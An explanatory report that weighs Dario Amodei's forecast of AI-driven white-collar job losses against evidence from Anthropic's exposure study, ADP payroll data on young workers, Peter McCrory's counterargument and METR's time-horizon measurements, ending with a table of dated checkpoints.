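The national unemployment rate depends on interest rates, trade policy and other factors besides AI, so researchers compare workers whose jobs AI affects heavily with workers whose jobs it barely affects. Anthropic published such a study in March 2026, drawing on the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by work task.

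The researchers gave every occupation a score for "observed exposure". They started from a database of the tasks in about 800 occupations and picked out those that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast. Each of these tasks counted towards the score if people used Claude for it at work often enough. It counted fully if Claude did it automatically, and half if Claude only assisted. Computer programmers had the highest score, with 75% of their work covered. Cooks, bartenders and lifeguards were among the 30% of workers whose occupations scored zero.

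The researchers used the government's household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those who scored zero. The two rates had moved similarly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

From the margin of error, the researchers estimated that they would notice if unemployment rose by about one percentage point more in the exposed group than in the other. The exposed group is a quarter of the labour force, so one point is roughly 400,000 people, or a quarter of a point on the national rate. The test could miss job losses smaller than that, but it would detect the losses Amodei described. If half of the office jobs held by people under 30 disappeared, the difference would exceed one point even if only a tenth of the 6.2 million people affected came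 from exposed occupations and were still looking for work.

The researchers expect that a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed quarter doubled from 3% to 6%, would be visible. In their second example, employers lay off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, and unemployment rises to 43% in the exposed quarter and 13% nationally. The national rate is within Amodei's range of 10–20%, but this example requires the loss of about a tenth of all jobs, including senior ones.

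The test misses graduates looking for their first job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last one. The researchers therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started new jobs each month. The share starting jobs in unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month, while the share starting jobs in exposed occupations fell and has averaged 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. Workers over 25 had no such drop.

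The 14% is barely statistically significant, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found work in other fields or gone back to university. The finding is a good reason to look at better hiring data, but it is not strong enough to rely on alone.

### Young workers in payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked more closely at young workers using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

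They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall for young workers was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure, so it has grown since Amodei made his forecast.

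The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from young people leaving or losing those jobs more often than before. This fits the step in the Axios article where employers stop creating and refilling posts, but not yet the next step, where they replace existing staff. The decline is also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Base pay has hardly reacted, and in Anthropic's September 2026 scenarios such a weak pay response pushes unemployment up.

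The authors call these descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. Education is the biggest complication. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well shrinks it to 8 points, which is not significant. Either the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, or AI weakened it by doing work that graduates are trained to do. Controlling for education removes both effects, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

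Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, though by November 2022 the exposed ones had returned to about their earlier relative position. The gap is also larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration. That makes it less of a problem for a forecast about law, finance and consulting.

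By contrast, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab had found nothing remarkable in the mix of occupations as of October 2025, according to Anthropic. They tracked this mix in the household survey, reasoning that a major restructuring of work would change how many people do each kind of job. Their method detects broad upheaval well but is poor at picking up a change confined to the youngest workers, who make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample.

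The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found an association between AI exposure and rising employment across whole sectors. It also describes a study by Tucker, who found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release, although part of that trend may predate it. These results are compatible, since a firm whose business grows because of AI can employ more people overall while hiring fewer beginners.

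Even on the ADP data, employment is far from the halving that Amodei forecast. The shortfall grew by 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Amodei's forecast will therefore come true only if the trend speeds up, as he expects it to.

### McCrory's argument

Peter McCrory of Anthropic, a co-author of the March study, found in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. He also made a forecast in an essay on X, which Lichtenberg quotes: "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now". McCrory specified that he meant unemployment caused by AI, so his forecast does not rule out a rise caused by a recession.

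His case rests partly on national figures. Job openings roughly equalled the number of unemployed people, and layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels. People were not changing occupation faster than before, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026). McCrory had also repeated the March study's comparison with newer data, and again found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people use Claude to automate.

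The rest of McCrory's case concerns how people use AI. Claude did not handle all of the tasks in any occupation. People who knew more about a subject succeeded more often with Claude and recovered better when it made a mistake. People who had used Claude for six months were more likely to treat it as a "thought partner" and got better results. McCrory argues that practice would not help if AI were good enough by itself. This is suggestive, but people who get poor results may stop using Claude, which would make the remaining users look more skilled.

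McCrory and Amodei disagree less than the headlines imply:

- **Timing.** McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027, and Amodei's to May 2030. If McCrory is right, AI will not have raised unemployment to 10% within about two years of the Axios interview. The last three years of Amodei's range would still be open.
- **What AI does now.** They conflict here. Amodei said in September 2025 that AI was already replacing jobs, and in January 2026 that it was becoming "a general labor substitute for humans". McCrory finds that it mostly makes skilled people more productive.
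- **Young workers.** McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed occupations has softened, though he finds it hard to separate AI from the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter money and remote work.
- **The long run.** McCrory concedes that the effects could be far larger if AI begins to automate innovation itself. He expects that any essential tasks it still can't do would limit the pace.

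Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing junior consultants and lawyers as fast as Amodei had described on *60 Minutes*, the effect should already be visible in McCrory's data. This would be a strong objection to the claim that AI was already replacing jobs in 2025, but it is a weaker one to Amodei's forecast, because he said at Davos that the effects were only just beginning, and because graduates who haven't been hired are hard to detect in McCrory's comparison.

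McCrory's figures also fit poorly with the boom Amodei expects. Labour productivity grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic. Economic growth of 5% with 10% unemployment would require productivity growth of more than 6% a year.

### How fast AI has improved

Amodei also forecast that AI models would improve rapidly, and that part of his forecast has held up much better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, however long the model takes, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's "time horizon".

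In March 2025, shortly before Amodei spoke to Axios, the best models could do tasks that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. AI can now do several days of a programmer's work if the task is clearly specified. They estimate that the length of task models can do doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

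Two independent analyses support METR's trend more strongly than its exact time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

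*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress since May 2025 more impressive, because all of it was above 30 minutes.

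AI is weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Hassabis's expectation at Davos that AI would first master work with easily checked answers. Work that requires judgment is harder to check because no computer can quickly tell whether a research plan or legal advice was wise.

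### Why employment lags behind capability

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why completing long tasks, such as a 27-hour one, does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Second, they come with full instructions, so AI should be compared with a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. Third, most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic measure of success. The second reason applies much less to new recruits than to experienced staff, because new recruits also know nothing about the project when they start.

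AI does worse in tests on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to check estimates, extrapolated from METR's chart, of the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. If AI improved as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, a factor of 33 would be a delay of about a year and a half. Naam finds that AI is improving more slowly at real work and that the gap is widening.

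AI's reliability matters as much as the length of the tasks it can do. Suppose a task takes an analyst ten hours, AI gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes an hour. She then spends an average of six hours per task, one on checking and five on redoing the failures. If AI gets it right 95% of the time, she spends an hour and a half. That saves the firm a great deal of labour, but it still needs someone who can recognise a bad answer. That person is usually experienced, which may be one reason employment has fallen only among the young.

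Adoption is slow as well. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but people were using Claude for only 33% of them, according to Anthropic. The 33% figure understates the use of AI as a whole because it leaves out other companies' models. Legal rules and the need for special software and human checks hold adoption back. For instance, a language model should be able to help authorise prescription refills, but Anthropic found no one using Claude for it.

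The effects may not stay small. The March study cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb which implies that, in some jobs, employment might change only after AI has reached every task. In such jobs, a company would keep its staff through years of improving AI, then need far fewer of them soon after AI reaches the last task. The small effects so far are therefore good evidence against the early part of Amodei's range, but much weaker evidence about 2029.

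### What would count for or against the forecast

Because of the lag, Amodei can also keep excusing a missed forecast by saying that adoption is about to catch up, unless the forecast is checked on fixed dates. January 2027 comes from his remarks at Davos about software engineers, and July 2027 is McCrory's deadline.

| By | For Amodei | Against Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | AI can do most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish | Engineers still do much of the work themselves |
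| July 2027 | Unemployment has risen at least one point more among highly exposed workers than among unexposed ones | No such difference, which counts only against the early part of his range |
| December 2028 | The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs is about 40% or more | The shortfall is below 30% |
| May 2030, jobs | Entry-level white-collar jobs have halved since May 2025 | They have fallen by less than a quarter |
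| May 2030, unemployment | The official rate has reached 10%, with exposed workers hit hardest | The rate has stayed below 10% without a large government programme to protect jobs |

The thresholds for 2028 come from the ADP data. At the recent pace, the shortfall would reach about 30% by the end of that year. It would have to be about 39% by then to be on a straight line to 50% by May 2030. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes monthly updates of the shortfall on its *Canaries Dashboard* (2026).

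Jobs and unemployment need separate rows because Amodei could be right about one and wrong about the other. Half of the junior jobs could disappear while unemployment rose only to about 6%. A financial crisis could also raise unemployment to 10%, matching his number, by putting builders and waiters out of work along with analysts. That would give little support to his reasoning, which is why the comparison between workers exposed to AI and unexposed workers matters.
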